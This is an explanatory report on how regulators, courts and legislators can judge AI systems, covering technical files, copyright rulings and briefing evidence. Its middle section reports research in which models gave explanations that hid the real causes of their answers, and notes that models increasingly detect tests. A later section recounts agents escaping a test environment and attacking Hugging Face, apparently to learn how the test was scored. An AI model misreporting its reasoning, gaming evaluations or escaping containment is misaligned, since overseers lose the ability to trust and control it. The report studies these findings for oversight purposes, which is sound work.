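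| 2 December 2027 | Technical files for Annex III systems, such as those for credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Technical files for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last line matters because older systems are largely exempt. If the company puts its credit formula on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption covers the type of system, not just the copies already sold, so a bank that buys the same formula in 2029 might still find that it has no technical file. Retraining the formula on new borrowers could change every number in it, and the company and the supervisor might well disagree about whether that is a change in design. Before asking for a file, an official should find out when the system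 went on sale and what has changed since.

Smaller firms will be able to fill in a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. The original Act offered this to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the amendment extends it to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. The form must still cover the elements of Annex IV, so its value to an official will depend on what the Commission simplifies. Leaving out descriptions of hardware would do little harm in a credit case, but shortening the results for particular groups of people would be a mistake, because a firm with 20 employees can sell a hiring tool that screens a million people.

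### Missing standards

An official who reads that the formula wrongly refuses 13.5 per cent of good borrowers still has to decide whether this is acceptable. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. Technical standards are supposed to make such requirements specific. If a system follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially recognised, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

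Most of these standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It presents the code of practice as a comparable tool, but following the code does not bring the same presumption.

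Without a standard, the provider must describe its own solution in the file, and each official has to judge it from scratch. Standards will make that easier, but they could lead officials to ask fewer questions. A supervisor who sees that a company followed the testing standard may not ask whether the test included young borrowers from the minority.

### Informing officials or showing compliance

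Article 11 gives the file two purposes, to demonstrate compliance and to let an authority check it. A company naturally cares more about the first. AESIA's guide shows how large the file could become. Annex IV calls for the provider's name, and the guide recommends also describing the roles and qualifications of the people who developed the system. For the annex's item on how the system interacts with other hardware, the guide suggests specifying whether the connection is by USB, Wi-Fi or 5G. In one of its invented examples, a start-up with a tool for choosing which employees to promote leaves the access details for its backup files with a notary for ten years.

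The guide is not binding, and some of this detail would help an engineer trace a fault. But a supervisor might have to search through a lot of it to find out whether the promotion tool treats women fairly. AESIA's examples include a master document that links each part of the file to the legal requirement it meets. A second index, arranged by the questions officials are likely to ask, would help nonexperts more and would cost the company very little.

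A well-organised file can still be false. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company several times without discovering the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (Case C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but had to act on signs of a problem. The EU now requires surprise inspections of makers of higher-risk medical devices, but the AI Act does not require outside inspection of a self-assessed credit formula.

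PIP is an extreme case, and most providers will not lie. The authority can also check an AI system more easily than an implant, because it can run the system on new cases. If the company's file gives an error rate of 10 per cent for borrowers over 30, a supervisor with access to the test data can recalculate that figure in an afternoon. If the figure is wrong, the supervisor has good reason to distrust the others. A correct figure would show only that the company reported its test accurately, so the supervisor would still have to ask whether the test included the right people.

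### Whether the authorities can read the files

Even a short review of a technical file needs someone qualified to do it. The amending regulation lists the late creation of national authorities as one reason for the delay. It also provides for the AI Office to have "adequate resources" and, in its preamble, enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it sets no staffing number and leaves funding to the normal budget process. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

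Authorities will probably differ widely in how well they can assess a technical file. Financial supervisors already examine banks' risk models, so they should have staff who can understand the credit formula. An equality body may have lawyers but nobody who can analyse a dataset, in which case its right to request tests is more valuable than its right to request documents. But the market surveillance authority needs people to run those tests, so the right will have no practical effect in a country that creates the authority without hiring them.

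### The provider's case

Providers object to the burden of the technical file. They have to write it before they can sell the system, update it with every relevant change and keep it for ten years. The EU concedes in the amending regulation that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, partly because the standards are late. Raposo (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment was "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time.

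The objection is strongest for the parts of the file that officials are unlikely to use, such as hardware details for a credit formula, and much weaker for test results by group, the reasons for design choices and the record of changes. A careful developer would need these anyway to know whether the product works, and a bank would be unwise to buy a credit model without them. Raposo is right that a delay does not make the duties lighter, but it gives the Commission time to write a simplified form that cuts the parts officials are unlikely to use.

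Providers also worry about confidentiality, since the file describes how a product works and what its weaknesses are. The Act largely addresses this concern by requiring authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, including trade secrets, and by letting them access source code only as a last resort. Confidentiality is therefore a poor reason to withhold the file from a supervisor.

But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the file. When Anthropic published its risk report, outsiders could point to claims they found weak. If a financial supervisor read the credit company's file and missed the 40 per cent, no journalist, researcher or refused applicant could spot the mistake. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, with the names and any penalties, but a file that an official wrongly accepted may never lead to a decision.

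## Explaining language models to courts and regulators

The small firm whose hiring tool runs on another company's language model could give an official a complete technical file and still not know why the tool preferred one applicant to another. Suppose the tool left a 58-year-old woman off the shortlist for an office job, and she complains that this was because of her age. The methods that worked on the toy credit formula are poorly suited to examining this tool.

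The formula had three inputs, but a language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and a CV together with the firm's instructions might come to 1,000 of them. Shapley values depend on every possible group of inputs. Three inputs form 8 groups, while 1,000 tokens form 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. Software can sample some of the groups, but the official would then get a thousand small scores for words such as "managed" and "since", and removing one word often changes what the words around it mean. Counterfactuals are also hard to use, because a CV can be rewritten in countless ways and there is no obvious method for deciding which rewrite is the smallest. The output can also differ from one run to the next, since many products choose each token partly at random.

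Unlike the formula, a language model will produce an explanation of itself whenever someone asks, which makes it tempting to skip the other methods. In the loan experiment, people gave up their own correct answers most readily after chatting with a language model.

### The model's own account

If the official asks the tool why it left the applicant out, the model generates the reply as it does any other text, by predicting what should come next. This procedure does not check the reply against the computation that produced the shortlist. The *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a language model produces before its answer, is better evidence because the answer builds on it. But the answer can depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

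Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they repeat the question with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions. If 4 other answers switch to the two options that nobody hinted at, an average of 2 each, then about 2 of the 30 switches would probably have happened without the hint. That leaves about 28 due to the hint. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 7 of those 28, it is faithful about 25 per cent of the time on this test.

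Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one set-up, they gave the model worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. This and similar hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The team read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint. The rest sounded reasonable. For example, without a hint, a model accepted that a footballer could shoot "from outside the eighteen", meaning the 18-yard box. With a hint towards "implausible", it gave that answer and explained that the phrase belonged to another sport.

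Another of their tests should worry a court more. The researchers described a black man making a phone call while a white man rolled up a car window, and asked the model which of them was trying to buy drugs. The model picked the black man. When the researchers swapped the two actions, it picked the black man again, but now explained that rolling up the window was the suspicious behaviour. Neither explanation mentioned race, and a judge who saw only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that race had affected the answer.

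Those models did not have the long training in step-by-step reasoning that later ones received. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models that had received it. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's reasoning did so 39 per cent of the time. Claude's reasoning was also longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so an official should not take length as a sign that the reasoning is faithful.

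Chains of thought look more reliable in other tests. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used no planted hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X, and checked whether they argued for the same yes-or-no answer both times. This happened in 13 per cent of question pairs with the small model GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, used hints that a model could exploit only by working something out, and the reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. A chain of thought therefore seems most reliable where the model needs it to reach the answer. A model probably doesn't need to work anything out to be influenced by an applicant's age, so that case is closer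 to the simple hints.

All these models are old, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the visible reasoning of frontier models was becoming a less dependable way to oversee them. Some products also show users only a summary of it, so an official should ask for the original reasoning.

For the hiring complaint, reasoning that mentions age is much stronger evidence than reasoning that doesn't. If the text includes a remark that the applicant will soon retire, the firm has a lot to explain. Suppose instead that the text doesn't mention age, and that the official had put the chance that age played a part at 50 per cent. If reasoning mentions such an influence only 25 per cent of the time, the lack of any mention lowers that chance to about 43 per cent. The 25 per cent figure comes from quiz questions and may not hold for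 age in CVs, but the lack of a mention is clearly not enough to clear the firm.

### Findings from inside the network

A developer could offer to examine the network itself instead of relying on the model's text. The field that studies networks this way is called *interpretability*. Its researchers look for *features*, which are patterns of activity that appear when the text concerns a particular thing, such as Texas. A *circuit* is a chain of features that influence one another on the way to an output.

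In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features and put in the pattern for California, and the model produced "Sacramento". The swap should not have had this effect if Texas had played no part in the computation.

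The same study found that the model gave a plausible but false explanation of its own arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

An intervention is good evidence of cause, but an official would still have to take several things on trust. Researchers label a feature "Texas" after looking at examples that activate it, and a feature labelled "older applicant" might partly track long experience. They also trace the circuit in a simplified stand-in for the network. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the stand-in alone matched the real model's output in about half of cases, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction that they can't interpret. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight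 from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the public sees mostly those successes.

A judge applying *Daubert* would want to know how often such findings are wrong, but no general error rate exists. The expert could at least predict an intervention's effect before making it, then repeat the intervention on unrelated features of similar strength. If suppressing those features raised the applicant's ranking just as much, the test would not show that the "older applicant" feature in particular had lowered it. An opposing expert would also need access to the network's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which many developers keep secret.

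### Logs, reruns and comparisons

The third source is a record of what happened. A useful log for the hiring tool contains the CV, the firm's hidden instructions, anything the tool looked up, the exact model version, its settings and the full output. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but for hiring tools this duty has been postponed to December 2027. The Act does not explicitly require these logs to include the prompt or the model version, so the official should ask about both early.

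With a good log, an examiner can run the same case many times, then change one thing and run it again. Suppose the tool shortlists the applicant in 60 of 200 runs with her real CV, and in 90 of 200 when the examiner changes the dates to make her 38. The examiner has to keep her experience the same, or the test will measure that too. The gap is 15 percentage points, and allowing for chance it is probably between 6 and 24. The tool therefore treats this CV worse when its owner is older.

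The test is less conclusive about the applicant's actual rejection. The tool rejects her 70 times in 100 with her real age and would reject her 55 times with the lower age. If a lower age never causes a rejection, it would have prevented 15 of those 70 rejections, or about one in five. The applicant has good evidence that age lowered her chances, but on these figures it probably did not change the result. Whether she wins may depend on whether the law requires age to have been decisive or only to have played a part.

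### Getty's photographs

Copyright cases have raised the harder question of what a model contains. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data included many of Getty's pictures. The High Court of Justice gave judgment in November 2025, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. By then Getty had dropped two of its claims. It dropped the claim over training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and the claim over generated pictures that resembled its own because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

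The judge, Joanna Smith, had unusually good technical help. Each side called a computer science professor, and the two agreed on almost everything and wrote a joint primer on the technology at her request. They explained that training adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting the noise. Each picture has only a small effect, and patterns that many pictures share have the largest effect. To generate a picture, the network starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt, without using any training picture.

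Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, calculated that the weights, at 3.44 gigabytes, were about 64,000 times smaller than one dataset used in the training, which took up about 220 terabytes. The weights therefore can't hold all the pictures, but they could hold some, since 3.44 gigabytes is enough for over 3,000 one-megabyte photographs. The experts agreed that networks can memorise individual pictures, mainly when the training data contain many duplicates, and that Stable Diffusion can produce near-copies.

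Getty accepted that the model stored no copies of its pictures, but argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because making it had involved copying. The judge held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and found that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Her finding was sound on the evidence, but it rested on a general account of training and on Getty's concession, so it does not prove that AI models never store their training data.

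### Watermarks and how often they appear

The trade-mark part of the case depended on tests. Some generated pictures carried a distorted Getty or iStock watermark. The experts agreed that this happened because many of the training pictures had the watermark. They could establish this from the outputs and the training data, without tracing any circuit.

It was much harder to establish how often watermarks appeared. Getty's lawyers and its expert, Hany Farid, produced them with several versions of the model, largely by using Getty's own captions as prompts. Both experts accepted that this proved only that watermarks were possible. Stability ran 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from real users, making 4,000 pictures with each version it tested, and a second set of prompts based on captions. With version 2.1, the two sets produced almost no watermarks.

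The High Court did not treat this as evidence that version 2 was free of them, and the arithmetic supports that. By the rule of thumb used for face matching, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,300 even if none of 4,000 pictures had a watermark. An article in evidence estimated that Stability's official channels produced 2 million pictures a day, so that rate would mean about 1,500 watermarked pictures daily. The uncertainty was larger than this, because four pictures made from the same prompt are not independent tests.

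Getty only had to show that each version had produced one such picture for a user in the UK. The judge found that versions 1 and 2 had done so for Getty's watermark, relying partly on complaints that ordinary users had posted online. One of these users had asked only for a photo of two girls hugging. For two later versions, 2,600 attempts produced no watermarks. A separate set of tests produced four watermarks, but the judge thought the prompts were unrealistic. Internal messages also showed that Stability's staff were removing watermarked pictures from the training data, which explained the improvement more clearly than analysing the weights would have.

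Poor records weakened some of Getty's evidence. Only six of the pictures it had collected from outside its own tests had a known model version, and the judge disregarded one of those because it predated that version's release. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the versions in the case. A court that wants to rerun a model has to make sure someone keeps a copy.

### Nine German songs

On 11 November 2025, a week after the English judgment, a Munich court appeared to reach the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the regional court in Munich*, GEMA argued that the models stored the lyrics in their parameters (or weights) and could reproduce them almost word for word, while OpenAI replied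 that its models stored only statistical patterns learned from texts, not any specific text.

According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the model's output from a simple prompt. PwC's *LG München* reports that the judges made this comparison with lyrics and found them too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

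The inference is a good one. If a ten-word prompt produces 200 words of a song and the model was not searching the web, the other words must have come from its weights. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage describing the probabilities of the memorised tokens as "often close to 100%". If each token had a probability of 99.9 per cent, the model would reproduce a 200-token verse perfectly about four times in five, but at 50 per cent it would practically never do so.

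Under German law, a work is reproduced if it is fixed in a physical form that people can perceive, even indirectly. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the model could still output them in recognisable form. OpenAI's description of its technology could therefore be correct without helping its defence. The court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them.

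Legal scholars disagree about the court's reasoning. Förster (2026) cites one who finds it convincing at its core and another, Alexander Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court mistook an incidental effect of training for copying. Peukert is right about single parameters, since each helps to produce many texts, but all of them together can still fix one song. Wyczik's objection is more about what copyright law should forbid than about what the model contains.

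### Why the courts diverged

| | Getty (London) | GEMA (Munich) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the claimant allege stored copies? | No | Yes |
| Technical account | Agreed by both experts | Disputed by the parties |
| Evidence that the model had memorised the claimant's works | None | Outputs that matched nine lyrics |
| Legal question | Has the model ever contained a copy? | Can people get the work back out? |
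| Finding | The weights are not an infringing copy | The weights reproduce the lyrics |

The first and third rows explain most of the difference. Both findings of fact can be true, because a model can memorise a famous lyric that probably appears on hundreds of websites and retain nothing recognisable of a photograph that appeared once in its training data. It is therefore better for a judge to ask which works the model reproduces, how completely, and after how much prompting than to ask whether "the model stores its training data", which is too general.

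In July 2026 the same Munich court ruled against Suno, a music generator, over six songs. Under its order, LG München I (2026), each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges considered research on extracting training data and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail. The article concludes that the ruling directly contradicts the one in Getty. That overstates the conflict, since nobody in Getty had tried to prove memorisation. The MP3 comparison works for the songs the model reproduces, but we can't infer anything from it about the rest of the training data. In Getty, Joanna Smith had refused to rely on analogies at all because the parties could not agree on them.

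The legal tests may still differ, and higher courts have not settled them yet. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". It refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns only the law, so it can't supply the evidence of memorisation that the trial lacked.

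The GEMA judgment is not final either, and Förster listed an appeal as pending in April 2026. The EU's top court may rule on the issue before that appeal is decided. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, points to a pending case there, C-250/25. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to that court suggested Google could be liable for copyright-infringing answers from its Gemini model.

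### Cause, tendency and what was said

A log is the best proof of what a model produced on a given occasion, and sometimes a court needs nothing more, for example when a chatbot has defamed somebody. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is likewise proof only of what the model produced. Officials can use it as a lead, but they should not base a finding about cause on it unless other evidence confirms the explanation.

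Establishing a model's tendency, meaning how often it does something, requires rerunning it on prompts that resemble real use, and on enough of them to estimate a rate. Getty's captions showed what Stable Diffusion could do, but only a much larger and more representative test would have shown how often it did so. Internal analysis is weak evidence of tendency, because a circuit traced for one prompt may not operate for the next.

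Establishing a cause requires an intervention, or an inference that rules out the alternatives, as in Munich. Changing the CV is usually a better intervention than changing a feature inside the network, because it takes less work, both sides can repeat it, and nobody has to trust a label for what the feature represents. Internal analysis is most useful when the suspected cause is something an examiner can't edit in the prompt, such as a hidden aim. The official with the 58-year-old's complaint should first secure the log and a copy of the model version, then run the comparison on age, and read the model's reasons mainly for ideas about what else to change.

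## Briefings and demonstrations for legislators

The official handling the 58-year-old's complaint can rerun one CV, but a legislator drafting a law on hiring tools has to consider the tools in general. Legislators usually get evidence about them from live demonstrations, accounts of incidents, test scores, charts of progress or expert reports. Each kind of evidence is uncertain in a different way.

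### Demonstrations and incidents

Suppose a vendor shows a committee its hiring tool ranking ten CVs sensibly. A campaigner then shows the same tool ranking a woman's CV below an identical one with a man's name. The campaigner has proved more, because one such result refutes a claim that the tool never does this, and ten sensible rankings aren't enough to establish it.

Neither of them has shown how often the tool makes this mistake. If it does so with 1 per cent of such pairs, a campaigner who tries 100 pairs beforehand has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one to show. A tool that fails one time in ten has a 73 per cent chance of completing three live runs without a mistake. The committee should ask how many attempts the presenter made, and bring its own CVs to test.

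An account of a real incident shows legislators a failure that nobody staged, and a good investigation can also show why it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that members of Congress demanded urgent action. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. Knowing this helps legislators draft a law, because a ban on using AI to commit crimes would do little about agents that no criminal was directing.

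LawAI, a legal research institute, helped organise a policy discussion of the break-in with a congressman, a Hugging Face manager and outside experts. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain agents. These announcements alone did not show how often such failures happen. The failures may have been getting more common, or the first announcement may have prompted the other organisations to check their records. To tell which, a legislator would need to know how many tests had run without an escape.

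### Test scores and charts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that allows fair comparisons between systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The figure alone doesn't show how hard the flaws were to find, or how much harmless code the agent also flagged. Its significance also differs for attackers and defenders, because an attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender who fixes 77 out of 100 still has 23 open.

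Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". Scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is, because real work is messier than a test. They can also understate how dangerous it is, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

A trend chart can show that scores have risen, but people also tend to use it to predict future scores. According to the same report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. If the earlier figure was exactly 10 minutes, the increase can be read as 20 minutes or as a tripling. Continuing the trend for another year would give 50 minutes on the first reading and 90 minutes on the second.

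| End of year | If it grows by 20 minutes a year | If it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2026 | 50 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 2027 | 70 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 2028 | 90 minutes | 13.5 hours |

By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The comparison is rough, because "often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but both columns look too low. A legislator shown such a chart should ask what the presenter assumed about its shape and whether other measures rose as fast.

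### What 7,300 state legislators clicked on

Legislators get far more briefings than they can read. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on what gets their attention. In late 2021, working with a nonpartisan AI think tank, the two researchers emailed nearly all US state legislators, about 7,300 people.

Schiff and Schiff assigned six versions of the email at random, combining three kinds of content with two ways of framing AI. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, background on the think tank and a link to its website. The framing stressed either economic and international competition or ethical and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another about rivalry between the US and China.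 Every email invited recipients to a webinar that December. They counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control and stories by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, the other figures would be 128 and 134. The researchers treat the two approaches as equally effective. Ethical framing worked as well as economic framing, whatever the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had done less on AI.

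Schiff and Schiff say the stories were as "persuasive" as expert information, and think that stories help legislators learn about the issue. They measured clicks, which can't support either claim. A click shows that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, wanted to see more, but not whether that person read the fact sheet, understood it or changed their mind. One reader of the Williams story might conclude that facial recognition usually identifies the wrong man, and another that it did so once, but both would count as engaged. An invented story might have drawn as many clicks. The experiment is good evidence on how to get a legislator's attention, at least in 2021, when AI was a much less prominent issue.

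Surveys have not filled the gap. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) reports on a follow-up questionnaire answered by 129 offices, just under 2 per cent of those invited. Of these, 96 per cent supported careful management of AI, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) covers a March 2026 poll answered by 40 members of Ohio's legislature. Most used AI in their work and believed it made them more efficient, but there was confusion about how to regulate it. Both surveys are small, and respondents may be unusually interested in AI. Legislators' opinions about AI and their use of it also don't show whether they would notice a misleading benchmark.

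### How people read "very likely"

Experts who brief legislators have to express uncertainty, and the best evidence on how readers interpret the words they use for it comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives such words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent, and "unlikely" means one below 33 per cent.

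*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group had the IPCC's table defining its probability terms, while the other saw the numbers beside the words every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

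In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability words to mean something closer to 50 per cent than intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27 per cent of readings overall matched the intended meaning, rising to 40 per cent when the numbers appeared alongside the words.

Misreading a phrase such as "very likely" can matter a lot. Suppose scientists write that a flood defence is "very likely" to fail, meaning they are 95 per cent sure. A legislator who takes the phrase to mean 70 per cent will put the chance that the defence holds at 30 per cent, six times the scientists' 5 per cent.

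Budescu partly blames the definitions, since the IPCC's range for "very likely" is much narrower than what most people mean by the term. When he and his colleagues used ranges closer to ordinary usage, the share of Australian and British answers consistent with the definitions rose from 26 to around 40 per cent. He recommends adopting such ranges and always printing numbers beside the words. The participants were members of the public. Legislators may do better with an aide to look up the table, but few legislators are scientists.

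Numerical likelihoods can still be hard to interpret. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two different kinds of statistics, so he reads them as expressing only how well the evidence fits a claim. Wording can also affect trust. A University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents found that some IPCC terms made people think scientists were "divided", according to *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025).

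### "Plausible" and "economists disagree"

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations. A synthesis like this can establish what researchers know and where they disagree, which no single demonstration or score can do.

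In their summary, Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Those outcomes cover nearly everything that could happen. A legislator can't tell whether they are meant to be about equally probable or whether one has an 80 per cent chance and another 5 per cent. Budescu's results suggest that many readers would interpret "plausible" as a probability towards the middle of the scale. Legislators can cite the sentence as a reason to prepare for several futures, but they can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between them.

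The summary describes disagreement in a similar way. It says economists "disagree" about AI's effect on jobs: some expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others argue that employment and wages could fall significantly. This describes the two positions fairly, but a reader can't tell whether economists are evenly split or a few dissent from a large majority. A finance committee might reasonably act differently in each case.

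Caution is reasonable because evidence about the future of AI is thin and a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Budescu notes that many people avoid exact numbers for this reason. But a wide range, such as "between 10 and 40 per cent", is also honest and gives a legislator more information than "plausible" does. The 2026 edition partly addresses this by adding forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. However, a hurried reader may assume that each of the four scenarios has a one in four chance of happening.

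Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity as robust, but say the evidence on risks from future systems rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A legislator can use this distinction even without a probability for each risk.

Any synthesis also goes out of date. This one covers evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face attack came five months after publication. It doesn't refute that conclusion, which concerned a much more serious event, but anyone quoting the conclusion now should give its date.

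Legislators may choose bad rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations launched in July 2026, identifies much the same problem. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

### Who explains technology to a legislature

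Someone has to turn such reports into advice on a particular bill, and from 1972 the US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for this. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes how it worked. The head of a committee asked for a study, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved it. The committee got the full report, and every member could read a summary. The OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

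Congress still has the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), among other support bodies. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team to take on the mission of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and the team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

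Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and that office published a study of generative AI for parliament six months after ChatGPT appeared. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could compete for experts. The institute can test models itself, which a research service normally can't. But it is part of the government, and a parliament also needs advice from people who don't answer to ministers.

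American states mostly improvise. The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026) describes a pending Alaskan bill that would create an AI task force of seven legislators. Democratic state lawmakers also compare bill language and industry lobbying in a private group chat, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Colleagues can warn one another about a lobbyist's argument, but there may be nobody among them who can check a technical claim.

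The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has argued for rebuilding it, thinks a new one would cost closer to $100 million. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI.

### The dispute over company witnesses

Legislators rely heavily on companies because they don't have enough advisers of their own. The best argument for this reliance is that many of the people who understand frontier models work for the firms that build them. Those firms also hold test results and incident records that no outsider has seen. Congress can't match the firms' salaries, so a committee that refused to hear from them would often know less. Kosar broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships that place technologists in Congress, especially if some of the fellows stay in government.

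Critics reply that companies choose what to leave out. Sludge (2026), an investigative news site, reports that a nonprofit called IFC takes congressional staff on trips built around briefings by company policy executives. IFC calls the trips "educational" and denies engaging in advocacy. It doesn't disclose its donors, but Google and Amazon, whose executives regularly take part, list it among the organisations they fund. Staff could come away from such a briefing with a lopsided picture even if every fact in it were correct. Kosar wants an independent broker who can help legislators understand "what they're not being told", and asks why Congress doesn't hire technical staff itself.

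People outside companies can also have an agenda when they brief legislators. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes how someone who had done little policy work got 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, starting with cold emails. Academics may be more widely acceptable. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to, but on ethical and social questions both parties ranked academics second on average.

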